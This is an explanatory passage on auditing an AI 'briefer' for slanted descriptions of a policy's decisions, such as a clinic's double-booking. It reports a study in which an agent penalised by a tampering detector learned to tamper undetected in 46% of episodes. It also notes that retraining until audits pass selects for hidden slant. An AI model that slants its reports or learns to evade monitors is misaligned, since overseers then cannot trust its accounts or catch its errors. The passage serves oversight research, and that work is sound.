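A program can check far more briefings than people can. It could apply the JANUS measures of order and wording, or change one detail and test whether the description changes, as Farquhar and colleagues did with the Welsh and English applicants. For the clinic, developers could tell the briefer that the policy had chosen double-booking, then repeat the request with reminder calls as the choice. If the briefer describes double-booking more favourably the first time, although the facts are the same, it is slanting its account towards the policy's choice. This test would miss a briefer that describes every schedule too favourably.

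If developers penalise the policy whenever an audit finds slant, it may learn to avoid detection. Uesato and colleagues trained an agent with a penalty from a tampering detector that had caught nearly every case in earlier tests. The agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and by the end it tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes. They suggest using a detector to decide whether to release a system, rather than only as a training penalty. Even then, developers who kept retraining until a briefer passed would gradually select for slant that the audit can't catch, so they should keep some audits in reserve.
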